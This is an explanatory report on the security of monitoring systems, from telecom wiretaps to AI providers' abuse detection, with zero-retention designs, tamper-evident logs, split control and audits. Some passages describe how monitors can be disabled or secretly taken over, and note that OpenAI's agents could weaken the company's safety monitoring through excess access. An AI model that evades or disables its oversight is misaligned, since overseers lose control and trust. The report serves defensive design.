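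Secrecy also affects the count of breaches. Landau says she was told in 2016 that US intelligence agencies knew of other break-ins to wiretap systems like the one in Athens, but the details have not been made public. According to Senator Wyden's office (2025), a CISA official, drawing partly on non-public reports, told the FCC of "numerous incidents of successful, unauthorized attempts" to obtain the locations of phone users in the United States.

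The public record could be misleading, because the same record can fit a monitoring system that prevents more harm than it causes and one that does the opposite. Suppose, as an invented example, that over ten years the public learns of 6 units of harm that monitoring prevented and 20 units that breaches caused. Those figures alone make monitoring look harmful overall. If only a tenth of the prevented harm became public, but all of the harm from breaches did, monitoring prevented 60 units and breaches caused 20. If three-quarters of the harm from breaches also stayed secret, monitoring still prevented 60 units, but breaches caused 80.

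The agencies and companies that do the monitoring could publish their own figures, but those need checking. *The FBI Said Phone Encryption Was Stymying It in Almost 8,000 Cases* (Meyer, 2018) reported that the FBI had said for seven months that encryption kept it out of 7,775 phones in a single year, when the real number was many times smaller. The FBI's forecasts have also been unreliable. According to Abelson and colleagues, an FBI unit warned in 1992 that encryption might make wiretaps useless within three years, which did not happen. Even an accurate count of locked phones would not show how many cases the police solved by other means. AI providers face a similar difficulty, because the owner of a blocked account might have failed anyway or moved to another service.

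With so little reliable data, opinion tends to follow the latest visible event. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor who once worked at the US Justice Department, used to be more sympathetic to the police than most academics in this debate. In Lostri, Rozenshtein and colleagues' *Susan Landau and Alan Rozenshtein Debate End-to-End Encryption (Again!)* (2024), a podcast recorded after Salt Typhoon, he said the hack had shifted his view. He was influenced more by how little the FBI had complained about locked phones for about five years, which suggested to him that hacking individual devices was working. He also predicted that another terrorist attack like the 2015 San Bernardino shooting, after which the FBI fought Apple over the gunman's locked iPhone, would push opinion back towards the police.

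## Can monitoring work without one central store of records?

An AI provider can do much of its monitoring without keeping customers' readable records in one central store. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic designed systems that let business customers keep the records themselves, although software still has to read them. Simpler, much older methods can shrink the central store, but each reduces what monitoring can detect.

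### Collecting less and deleting sooner

Data minimisation means collecting and keeping no more than a task requires. The most obvious way to do this is to keep records for less time. If records arrive at a steady rate, a store that keeps them for 7 days instead of 30 holds about a quarter as many.

Seven days of records is enough to catch an agent that misbehaves within one session, or somebody who sends hundreds of versions of a forbidden request in an afternoon. But the provider can't link two events that happen two weeks apart, because it deletes the record of the first before the second happens. It could therefore miss part of a slow pattern, such as the invented example in which ten accounts sent thirty requests about the same small hospital.

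A provider can also keep only the records that a filter marks as suspicious. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells access to several companies' models through its Bedrock service. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that AWS keeps only flagged traffic for most OpenAI models but all traffic for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 5.1, in both cases for up to 30 days. If a filter flagged one request in a thousand, a service handling a million requests a day would have 30,000 requests stored after 30 days instead of 30 million. But the store would probably contain none of the thirty requests about the hospital, since each looked like ordinary office work.

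The last option is to keep a conclusion and discard the text behind it. Even under ordinary zero data retention, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the programs that sort requests by risk, to enforce its rules. A risk score reveals little by itself. But a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). To notice the interest in the hospital, the provider would have to record which organisation each request concerned. A list of who had asked about whom would be sensitive metadata, like the records in the FBI's breached system.

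### Why businesses objected to compulsory retention

Anthropic's 30-day rule created legal and administrative work for its customers. A bank that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data may have to notify its own customers, change its contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits. Anthropic says the businesses it consulted generally understood the security argument, but many, especially in regulated industries, found it difficult to use the models on these terms.

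Many businesses also objected to Anthropic's choice of reviewers. Reviewers can confirm real misuse and dismiss false alarms, but the businesses wanted their own staff to review alerts because those staff already had the training and clearance.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed its private questions, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. A secret test loses some of its value once the model's developer holds a copy, even if no one steals it.

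Anthropic wrote in an August risk report, quoted by Axios, that the rule would be unpopular and could hurt its business, "especially if competitors do not follow". OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August 2026 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system it said would let it keep offering zero data retention. News of Anthropic's own alternative leaked the next day, and the company announced it on 1 September as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

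Anthropic developed its design with more than 100 customers, including large US banks. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* cautions that this was a self-selected group of large buyers, not a survey of the market, so the design may suit a bank with a large security department better than a small firm.

### The two designs

In both systems, software looks for patterns across a customer's requests while the customer controls the stored content. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes the first system. Pogorelec's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) describes the version of the second that customers can now use.

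| | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Where the content sits | On the customer's systems, or encrypted on OpenAI's | In the customer's own cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys | The customer | The customer, if it chooses this option |
| Where detection runs | In automated systems, at a location OpenAI has not specified | In systems run by Anthropic, or by Amazon or Google on some of their services |
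| What the provider's staff learn | The category and severity of an alert | Not specified |
| Who reviews an alert | The customer's staff | The customer's staff |
| Who can enforce | OpenAI, and the customer over its own users | The customer over its own users. Anthropic has not explained when it would step in |

Anthropic's alerts, called "Safety Cases", contain no prompts or responses. The customer's security team can read them in its own cloud storage or feed them into the software it uses for other security alerts.

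Anthropic's system is further along. It reached public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported on 23 November, in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The beta does not yet support Microsoft's cloud. On Bedrock, the temporary exception that allows zero data retention for the Fable models ends on 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all traffic for up to 30 days.

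OpenAI planned to start its rollout and publish a technical paper in September. Neither seems to have happened by early December, so outsiders know the design mainly from the August preview.

Both designs give customers more to do. Gogia argues that zero data retention shifts the work of investigating an incident to the customer. OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents sent fewer than one session in 10,000 to human reviewers. At that rate, a bank with 50,000 sessions a day would have fewer than five alerts to investigate daily. A firm with 300 sessions a day would average less than one alert a month, but it might have nobody qualified to judge it.

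Customers also lose some features. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, they can't submit large batches of requests for later processing or use the agents that Anthropic hosts, because both depend on Anthropic storing their data for a while. Customers that use their own encryption key also lose a feature that makes the most capable models answer in a fixed format.

### What the provider's software can still read

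With these designs, a thief who copied the provider's disks should find no readable business records. But the detection software has to decrypt the content to look for patterns. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* points out that a company can truthfully promise that its employees cannot see the data even though its systems can.

With customer-managed keys, the storage service usually encrypts the records, then locks the encryption key with a second key that the customer controls. Someone who steals the disks gets only scrambled data. To read a record, the monitor needs the customer's key service to unlock the encryption key. The key service can log each request, and the customer can withdraw permission at any time.

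However, an intruder who takes over the monitor also gains its permission to request records. The logs may not reveal the intrusion, because the monitor normally reads nearly everything. If the same software could read a thousand customers' separate stores of records, an intruder who compromised either the software or the system that sends out its updates could reach all of them.

This is still better than a central store, because the intruder would have to collect the data from each customer through a running system, and any customer that noticed could cut off access. With a central store, the intruder might copy everything at once, and the customers could do nothing about it. On services where Amazon or Google runs the detection, an intruder at Anthropic would not automatically reach the customers' records.

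The new designs may increase the amount of stored data compared with the original form of zero data retention. A law firm that once had no lasting record of its prompts at any AI provider may now have to keep one in its own cloud account. A thief could steal this record, and a court could order the firm to produce it. Neither company has said whether a court could also demand it in a lawsuit against the AI provider. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that customers can store the data under their own retention policies. Anthropic has not said how many days of traffic its software needs to examine, so customers cannot work out how much extra data they will hold or how gradual a pattern the software could still detect.

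Both companies' retention rules also have exceptions. According to its documentation, Anthropic may keep flagged conversations for up to two years even with zero data retention. The documentation is unclear on whether this applies to Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Pogorelec's account suggests that it does not, since Anthropic and its cloud partners are supposed to keep no copies once the data has reached the customer's storage. If the exception did apply, Anthropic could still end up with the most sensitive conversations. OpenAI keeps images its systems flag as possible child sexual abuse material for staff to review, because US law requires it to report such material.

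In August, *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* criticised both companies for not publishing an independent audit of their designs. Neither seems to have published one as of December. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring systems, among other things, but it is unclear whether this includes Private Safety Processing. Gogia considers the design entirely feasible and thinks the hard part is verifying it.

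### Patterns across several customers

The designs should work well when all the evidence is in one customer's records. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave Axios the example of somebody who asks in one conversation about a weakness in a company's software, and in another about remote access or what security tools can detect. The designs should also work well for detecting stolen credentials, because the customer's own history shows what normal use looks like.

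Patterns that span several customers are harder to detect. If the ten accounts asking about the hospital belonged to ten different companies, each company's store would hold only three ordinary requests, and software that examined one store at a time would find nothing. The software could read several stores together, but an intruder who took it over would then reach more records. It could also send short extracts to a central place for comparison, but this would create a new pool of metadata.

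OpenAI lists coordination across accounts as a threat, and Anthropic says detection has to connect records from different accounts. Neither has said whether its software would compare different customers' accounts.

The gap may be fairly small in practice, because both companies offer these arrangements only to eligible organisations. If someone opened ten consumer accounts, the provider would still keep their conversations under its usual retention rules. But this also leaves consumers' conversations in the provider's store, where an intruder could reach them.

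### When the customer is dishonest or has been hacked

If an employee misuses a model, the employer has good reason to act on an alert. If the whole company is involved, its security team can ignore the alert, and whoever controls the storage may be able to delete the records. Filters that check each request as it arrives would still work, but they cannot recognise a pattern across several requests.

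OpenAI's design partly deals with this problem, because the company receives each alert's category and severity and can use them to decide whether to act. However, a firm hired by a hospital to test its defences might trigger an alert with the same category and severity as a gang planning to extort the hospital. The firm could appeal by showing OpenAI its conversations, but these may be what it most wanted to keep private.

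Anthropic has not said what it learns from an alert, so how it would respond to a dishonest customer is less clear. On Bedrock, AWS can ask customers about suspicious activity and suspend those that break the rules or do not reply.

An honest customer's cloud account can also be hacked, as the European Commission's was after the Trivy compromise. An intruder with enough access might read the stored prompts, although the damage should be limited to that customer. The intruder might also read the alerts to see whether anyone had noticed the break-in, much as the Salt Typhoon hackers read administrators' email. A customer could reduce this danger by keeping the monitoring records in a separate account with different administrators. It would also help if the provider kept copies of the alerts, since an intruder in the customer's account could not delete them.

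### Confidential computing and attestation

Customers currently have to trust the provider's description of what its detection software does with their content. Confidential computing, which processes data inside protected hardware meant to keep even the machine's operator from reading it, could replace some of that trust with a technical check. In a monitoring system it might work as follows:

1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts it with a key that the operator cannot read.
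2. The detection software loads into this area, and the processor calculates a fingerprint of it, a short code that changes if anybody alters the software.
3. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key tied to the chip. This signed statement is the attestation.
4. The customer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of an approved version. If they match, it releases the key to the stored records.
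5. The software reads the records inside the protected area and sends out an alert if it finds a problem.

An intruder with an administrator's password could then control the server but not read the prompts. If the intruder altered the detection software, its fingerprint would no longer match and the key service would not release the key.

Attestation identifies the software but does not show that it is trustworthy. An approved program could still have a flaw, or put too much of a conversation into its alerts. An independent reviewer would have to read the code to check, but the provider may not want to reveal the rules it uses to detect misuse.

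Updates are a further difficulty because every new version has a new fingerprint. If the provider updated the software weekly, each customer would have to approve 52 versions a year. Most would probably let the provider approve them automatically, which would mean trusting the provider again. An intruder who controlled the approval system could get malicious software accepted, just as LiteLLM's official system signed a malicious release in October.

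In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads an OpenAI team that builds privacy technology, argues that these techniques can give stronger guarantees than a written policy. Tetali lists software updates, appeals, incidents and deciding whom to trust among the unsolved challenges. OpenAI's preview of Private Safety Processing mentions neither confidential computing nor attestation, so it is unclear whether the system will use them.

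The hardware has weaknesses too. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three attacks, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, on protected hardware from Intel and AMD. All three required physical access to the server, but the equipment cost no more than about $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail could also extract keys used for attestation, which would let an unprotected computer pass as a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these protections to withstand someone with physical access.

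In January 2026, researchers at the German security centre CISPA disclosed StackWarp, a flaw in AMD processors. An attacker needed control of the host computer's software to exploit it, but not physical access. Confidential computing is supposed to protect against attackers with that control. AMD released a fix.

These attacks require attaching equipment to a server, which a criminal who breaks in over the internet cannot do, so the protection may still stop many remote intruders. It is weaker against the company that owns the data centre, a disloyal technician there, or a government that can compel either to help. A customer that mainly fears these threats would be safer keeping the records and running the detection on its own machines.

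### Cameras that send alerts instead of footage

Camera networks can avoid a central store more easily, because a camera can analyse its own video. A shop's camera might send a message with one still picture when it detects someone in the storeroom at night. Ten such alerts might come to a few megabytes, while a camera that streams video to a central store at two megabits a second sends about 22 gigabytes a day.

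Someone who broke into the shop's cloud account would then find a few pictures of the storeroom instead of weeks of video. This protection would disappear if the account could also open a live view, as the support account at Verkada could. An intruder who took over the camera itself could still watch whatever it was pointed at, so on-device analysis would have done little for the Israeli farmer, whose camera the hackers took over directly.

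Alerts can also be more revealing than raw video. A list of licence plates with times and places is a small file, but it can show where thousands of people drove, and a thief could search it immediately. A camera that reports only the number of passing cars would be much safer, but it couldn't help find a stolen car.

If cameras send only alerts, investigators also can't search later for something the cameras weren't watching for. Storeroom alerts would not help if somebody stole a bicycle outside the shop. Each camera could instead keep its own video for a few days and release a section when the owner asked for it. Someone who wanted to steal all the video would then have to break into every camera, but an arsonist could destroy the evidence along with the camera.

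For an AI monitor, the closest equivalent would be software that runs entirely inside the customer's cloud account and sends out only alerts. Neither company has said that its design goes this far. The customer could check everything the software sent out, but could also study its rules or tamper with them, so the provider would have to trust the customer not to switch the monitor off.

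## Can the people and software that run the monitoring be checked?

Even if AI companies let customers hold their own records, somebody still has to run the detection software. Phone companies and police forces will also still keep wiretap records in central systems. Several safeguards can limit what an intruder or dishonest employee does with such a system. Most expose abuse only after it has happened, and they fail if an intruder who controls the system also controls the safeguard.

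### Comparing authorised requests with actual activity

Reconciliation means comparing authorised requests with what the system did. If courts have approved 40 wiretaps and the switches are running 41, the operator needs to explain the extra one. A daily comparison would catch an unauthorised tap within about a day, so it mainly limits an intruder's ability to make the system act. It does little against someone who copies the list of targets. Whoever makes the comparison also needs both lists, which creates another copy to protect.

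Even a tiny discrepancy can be worth following up. Prevelakis and Spinellis recall the case of Clifford Stoll, a network administrator who looked into a 75-cent accounting error in 1986. After ten months, much of it spent reading logs, he tracked down a German programmer who was selling US military secrets to the KGB.

Reconciliation fails if either list is false. In Athens, for example, the intruders kept the tapped numbers out of the switch's official register.

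The authorisation can also be false. *WarrInt* (Ukani, Greer and colleagues, 2026) describes how Verizon gave a woman's address to her stalker in September 2023 after receiving a fake search warrant. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) mentions a Brooklyn prosecutor arrested in 2016 for forging judges' signatures to spy on a love interest for about a year. An auditor who compared orders with disclosures would have found an order for each disclosure.

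Ukani and colleagues built a prototype to help companies spot such forgeries. After a judge signs an order, the court's software reads the text, signs it with a secret key and prints the result as a barcode on an extra page. The company's software compares the barcode with the order it received and highlights any differences for a person to assess. The team developed and tested the system with 257 real federal documents, and it detected every forgery attempted in the tests. The system cannot help if an investigator lies to the judge. The prototype also relies on a Google service to read the pages, so a court that adopted it unchanged would show sealed orders to an outside supplier.

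In an AI monitoring system, reconciliation works best for checking the human reviewers. If the monitor flagged 1,000 conversations last month and reviewers opened 1,003, a supervisor can ask about the extra three. The monitor's own reading is much harder to check because it has permission to read nearly everything. The company could compare the number of sessions the monitor read with the number that took place, but this would not reveal what else happened to the text after the monitor received it.

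### Separating logs, duties and suppliers

An intruder who controls a system can usually change the logs stored on it. To guard against this, the system can immediately send each entry to a second machine that accepts new entries but does not let the sender delete old ones. This mainly limits falsification of earlier entries, since the intruder could still stop the flow of entries or send false ones but could not remove those that had already arrived.

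The second machine needs different administrators. If one password opens both, the intruder can wipe both. Anthropic says its reviewers cannot alter the log of their own access, but that does not rule out changes by the log's administrators.

The second machine should also hold as little as possible. An entry can record that reviewer 12 opened session 4071 without copying the session. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) asks developers of AI agents to log much more, including the agents' inputs, tool calls and rejected plans. It also asks organisations that deploy agents to protect the logs and make tampering evident. Such detailed logs would help investigators reconstruct an incident, but they would be as attractive to a thief as the monitor's main store.

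Separation of duties means that whoever reads the records cannot also change the monitor's rules or stop the systems it watches. Someone who stole a reviewer's password could read flagged conversations, but could not switch off an alert or suspend a customer. The theft would still do harm, but the thief would get only one or two of the four possible gains.

This protection disappears if one account can override all the others, as the GitHub owner's credential could in LiteLLM's October breach. It also weakens in small teams, where people cover for each other during holidays and often keep the extra access afterwards. AI agents need similar limits, and no agent should be able to change the settings of the system monitoring it. OpenAI's agents could weaken the company's safety monitoring only because they had enough access to do so.

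Suppliers often have broad access that they rarely use, and intruders exploited suppliers in both the FBI and Verkada breaches. A safer support account than Verkada's would open only when a customer asked, reach only that customer's system and close after the job. If a supplier needs two hours of access in a 30-day month, the account would be open about 0.3% of the time. An intruder inside the supplier could still wait for the next support session, so the customer should also record what happens during each one.

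These limits reduce all four gains, but they help less when attackers get in through the supplier's software. The attackers who hijacked the Trivy scanner did not need a support visit, because LiteLLM was already running the scanner in the same environment as the publishing credentials.

### How a log can reveal tampering

A tamper-evident log is a record built so that later deletions or changes can be detected. The simplest kind is a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data, and in a chain each entry's hash is calculated from the entry and the hash before it.

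Suppose a log records which sessions a reviewer has opened and gives each entry a code. To keep the arithmetic easy, the log calculates each new code by multiplying the previous code by three, adding the session number, and keeping the last two digits.

| Entry | Session opened | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 3 × 0 + 12 = 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 47 | 3 × 12 + 47 = 83 | 83 |
| 3 | 33 | 3 × 83 + 33 = 282 | 82 |

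If the reviewer deletes the entry for session 47, the code for session 33 is wrong. It should now be 3 × 12 + 33 = 69, but the log still has 82. A real hash is much longer, and nobody should be able to find a different entry that gives the same code.

However, a reviewer who controls the whole log can replace 82 with 69. The shortened log is then consistent, so nobody who sees only the log can tell that an entry is missing. An outside party who had written down the latest code, 82, would notice the change. That party does not need to see the entries, so this check gives a thief very little more to steal.

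The company must send the codes to the outside party often. If it sends one every hour, an intruder can rewrite up to an hour of entries without contradicting any code already sent.

Checking a long chain from the beginning is slow, so in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach arranged the codes in a tree instead. Auditors can ask the log's operator to prove that an entry is still there and that today's log is consistent with the version they saw before. For a log with a million entries, such a proof needs roughly 20 codes instead of a million. Crosby and Wallach's system handled more than 1,750 new entries and 8,000 audits a second.

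Crosby and Wallach also note that the protection covers only entries made before the intruder took over. After that, the intruder can record false events or leave out real ones. And the mathematics doesn't help if auditors never ask for a proof.

Researchers have begun to adapt these logs to AI. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) proposes tamper-evident records for AI agents that use tools, with the checks anchored on a blockchain, a shared ledger outside the operator's control. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) describes a system that produces receipts for decisions made under an AI policy. Its designers have not built a public service or an outside witness, so a user would still need someone independent to hold the latest code.

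### Splitting control among several people

Some actions, such as unlocking an entire archive or switching off a monitor, are too dangerous for one person to take alone. Under split control, several custodians share the authority and a minimum number of them must agree. Customer-managed keys are a simple version with two parties.

Suppose five custodians share control and three must approve. Each has an independent 5% chance of being compromised, through a stolen password, a bribe or a threat. There are ten ways to choose three people from five, so the chance that exactly three are compromised is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95², or about 0.11%. Adding the chances for four and five gives about a 0.12% chance that at least three are compromised.

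Custodians also fall ill and miss phone calls. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, three or more will be unavailable at once about 0.9% of the time, and a legitimate request will then fail.

| Approvals needed (invented figures) | Intruder can approve | Legitimate request fails |
|---|---|---|
| One sole custodian | 5% | 10% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.001% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 0.9% |
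| All five | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring approval from three of five custodians is more secure than relying on one, and approval is more often available. Requiring all five is very secure, but the organisation would be unable to get approval two-fifths of the time.

These figures understate the risk if the custodians share software, an employer or an office. Suppose all five approve requests with the same software, and there is a 1% chance that an intruder takes it over. The chance of an improper approval rises to about 1.1%, more than nine times as high, and adding more custodians would hardly help. If they share an employer, one executive could pressure all five, or one court could order the company to make them approve. A power cut at a shared office could also make them all unavailable. Similarly, LiteLLM's two-engineer rule failed in October because one intruder could act as both engineers.

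Split control also takes time, and an AI agent could do a great deal of damage while three people discussed whether to pause it. It makes more sense to let the monitor or one member of staff pause an agent, and to require several people to approve changes to the monitor's rules or bulk access to records. An intruder could still cause disruption by pausing every agent, but would find it harder to read the archive or disable the monitor.

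### Research on accountable surveillance

Since at least 2012, researchers have combined these methods in designs for wiretaps and warrants. Bates, Butler and colleagues observed in *Accountable Wiretapping* (2012) that existing US wiretap systems often assumed their operators were trustworthy. Their design added tamper-evident logging without rebuilding the phone network. They estimated that three ordinary PCs could handle all the wiretaps then running in the United States, so the cost of equipment was hardly an obstacle. But the design also kept encrypted copies of everything the wiretaps collected so that courts and auditors could examine them, which would make the keys to those copies worth stealing.

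Kroll, Felten and Boneh went further and tried to prevent unauthorised access. They published a draft while the White House was planning to leave the NSA's mass phone records with the phone companies. Princeton CITP's *Secure protocols for accountable warrant execution* describes a system with a court, an investigator and a company that holds the records. The court publishes a sealed version of each order, which it can open later if someone challenges the order. The investigator can read a record only with a valid order for it and the order's published seal. The company may not learn which record the investigator has read, and in that case its staff cannot leak the target's name.

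The team found the protocol "reasonably fast even for data sets of national scope" and released the code it had used to measure performance. This design limits unauthorised reading and hides the list of targets from the company, but it does not protect anyone from a bad order. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that a government can get a warrant by labelling a journalist's source a criminal.

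In 2018, Frankle and colleagues proposed a system to show the public that judges, police and technology companies were following the rules. Many US surveillance orders are sealed, and judges sometimes forget to unseal them. In the system, a judge who signs an order posts a "commitment" to a public ledger. This code reveals nothing about the order but lets the judge prove later what it contained. When the police ask a company for data, they post another commitment, along with a mathematical proof that the request matches an order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. Anyone can then check the requests against the orders without learning who the targets are.

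The system can also produce national statistics without collecting each judge's figures in one place. A judge who had issued 7 orders might send 20 to one court, 35 to a second and −48 to a third. These add up to 7, but no court can work that out from its own number. Each court adds up the numbers it receives from all the judges, and the courts then combine their totals. The actual design uses twelve courts, and the judges' figures stay secret unless an intruder takes over all twelve. However, all twelve must take part, so if each were unavailable 1% of the time, the calculation would fail about 11% of the time, although a six-monthly report can usually wait a day.

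Frankle and colleagues added up figures from 1,000 simulated judges in under 20 seconds, but counting how many judges had issued more than a certain number of orders took tens of minutes for a few hundred judges. They used random data and ran everything on one computer, so the tests do not show how the system would perform with real courthouses and unreliable connections.

The paper acknowledges that no technology can force people to record what they do. If a police force and a company secretly agreed to leave a request off the ledger, the public would see nothing. The paper suggests that judges could check the ledger when prosecutors present the data as evidence, but this would miss data that never reaches a courtroom.

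Stephen Smith, a federal magistrate judge whose proposals had inspired the project, told MIT CSAIL (2018) that he hoped court administrators would embrace the idea once "this proof of concept becomes reality". No court appears to have adopted it. The obstacles are now mostly in how courts work, since the calculations have been fast enough for years. The design assumed that someone would issue judges digital keys for signing their entries, but eight years later Ukani and colleagues found that the federal courts still needed to set up a system for this. Three senators had proposed a law requiring digital signatures on court orders, but it did not pass. Many courts have gone back to filing sealed documents on paper because they worry about the security of their computers.

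### What auditors in Illinois will examine

An independent auditor can look for problems that would not appear in any log, such as a shared administrator password or an alert that nobody reads. From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require annual audits of large AI developers. The AI safety laws in California and New York do not require independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

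The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this duty to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 100 trillion trillion operations. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all the material it reasonably needs, but the developer can require the auditor to read it on site and take no copies, which should prevent secrets from also being stored at the auditor's office. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

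The Act contains much less about the security of monitoring. Developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and the auditor checks whether they have followed it and the Act's other requirements. The only cybersecurity practices the framework must cover are those that protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A thief could copy millions of customers' prompts from a safety monitor without touching any weights. The theft would probably not count as a catastrophic risk either, because the Act reserves that term for incidents involving an AI model that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

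The framework must also cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around the systems overseeing it. An auditor could therefore check whether an AI agent can disable its monitor, and might find weaknesses that would help a human intruder too. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls. A developer could widen the audit by promising in its framework to protect its monitoring records, but the Act does not require it to.

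An annual audit can also miss a breach that begins the following week. And somebody has to act on the findings. Verkada failed to do so after its consultants' assessment. The Illinois report must describe any material failures to comply and may recommend improvements, so ignoring either would at least be more visible.

The European Union's AI Act requires automatic record-keeping and human oversight for high-risk systems. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* warns that keeping records does not by itself satisfy the oversight requirement.

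### What to do when a monitor fails

If a monitor stops working, the service it watches can either stop too or carry on unwatched. Phone companies can hardly ever stop their service. Ericsson designed the switches in the Athens case so that technicians could change the software without restarting them, because an interruption would cut off calls and could leave people unable to reach the emergency services. A company whose AI agents tidy up old code can stop them for an afternoon with little disruption.

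Suppose a company's agents run 10,000 sessions an hour, and one session in a million would do $1 million of damage unless a monitor stopped it. Running the agents without the monitor costs an average of $10,000 an hour in damage. If stopping the agents costs $20,000 an hour in lost work, the company should let them continue.

That calculation assumes the monitor failed by chance. If an attacker disabled it to misuse the agents, harmful sessions might be ten times as common, and running the agents unmonitored would cost $100,000 an hour. The company will often not know the cause for the first few hours. But if everything had to stop whenever the monitor did, anyone who could crash the monitor could shut down the whole service. An attack on a licensing service for AI chips would work in much the same way.

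The company can avoid some of this dilemma by deciding in advance which tasks may continue. It might still let agents read files and draft changes, but not publish code, move money or send data outside the company. A simpler backup monitor could watch for the most dangerous actions, preferably with different software and administrators so that the same flaw does not disable both. The company could also save the unwatched sessions and review them later, but this would not prevent damage and would mean storing records that some customers were promised nobody would keep.

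A monitor that someone has secretly taken over is more dangerous than one that has crashed, because it may go on reporting that all is well. One way to check for a takeover is to send the monitor harmless test cases that it should flag. If it normally catches 90% of them, the chance of it missing three in a row by bad luck is only one in 1,000. The test is much less useful for detecting an intruder who only reads the monitor's records, because that wouldn't change what the monitor flags.

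Once staff distrust a monitor, they should quickly remove its power to suspend accounts or stop systems. They should also save its logs on separate equipment and discuss the problem on a channel the monitor cannot read. Deciding when to cut off an intruder is harder. Vodafone Greece probably alerted its intruders by removing their software, but every extra hour spent watching an intruder may expose more customers' records. A company could limit the harm by blocking access to the most sensitive records first, although a careful intruder might notice that too.

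Few organisations will have handled such an intrusion before. Prevelakis and Spinellis wanted Interpol, the international police organisation, to set up a team of computer forensics specialists that countries could call on. A company would be wise to choose outside investigators before anything goes wrong and give someone other than the monitor's administrators the authority to call them.
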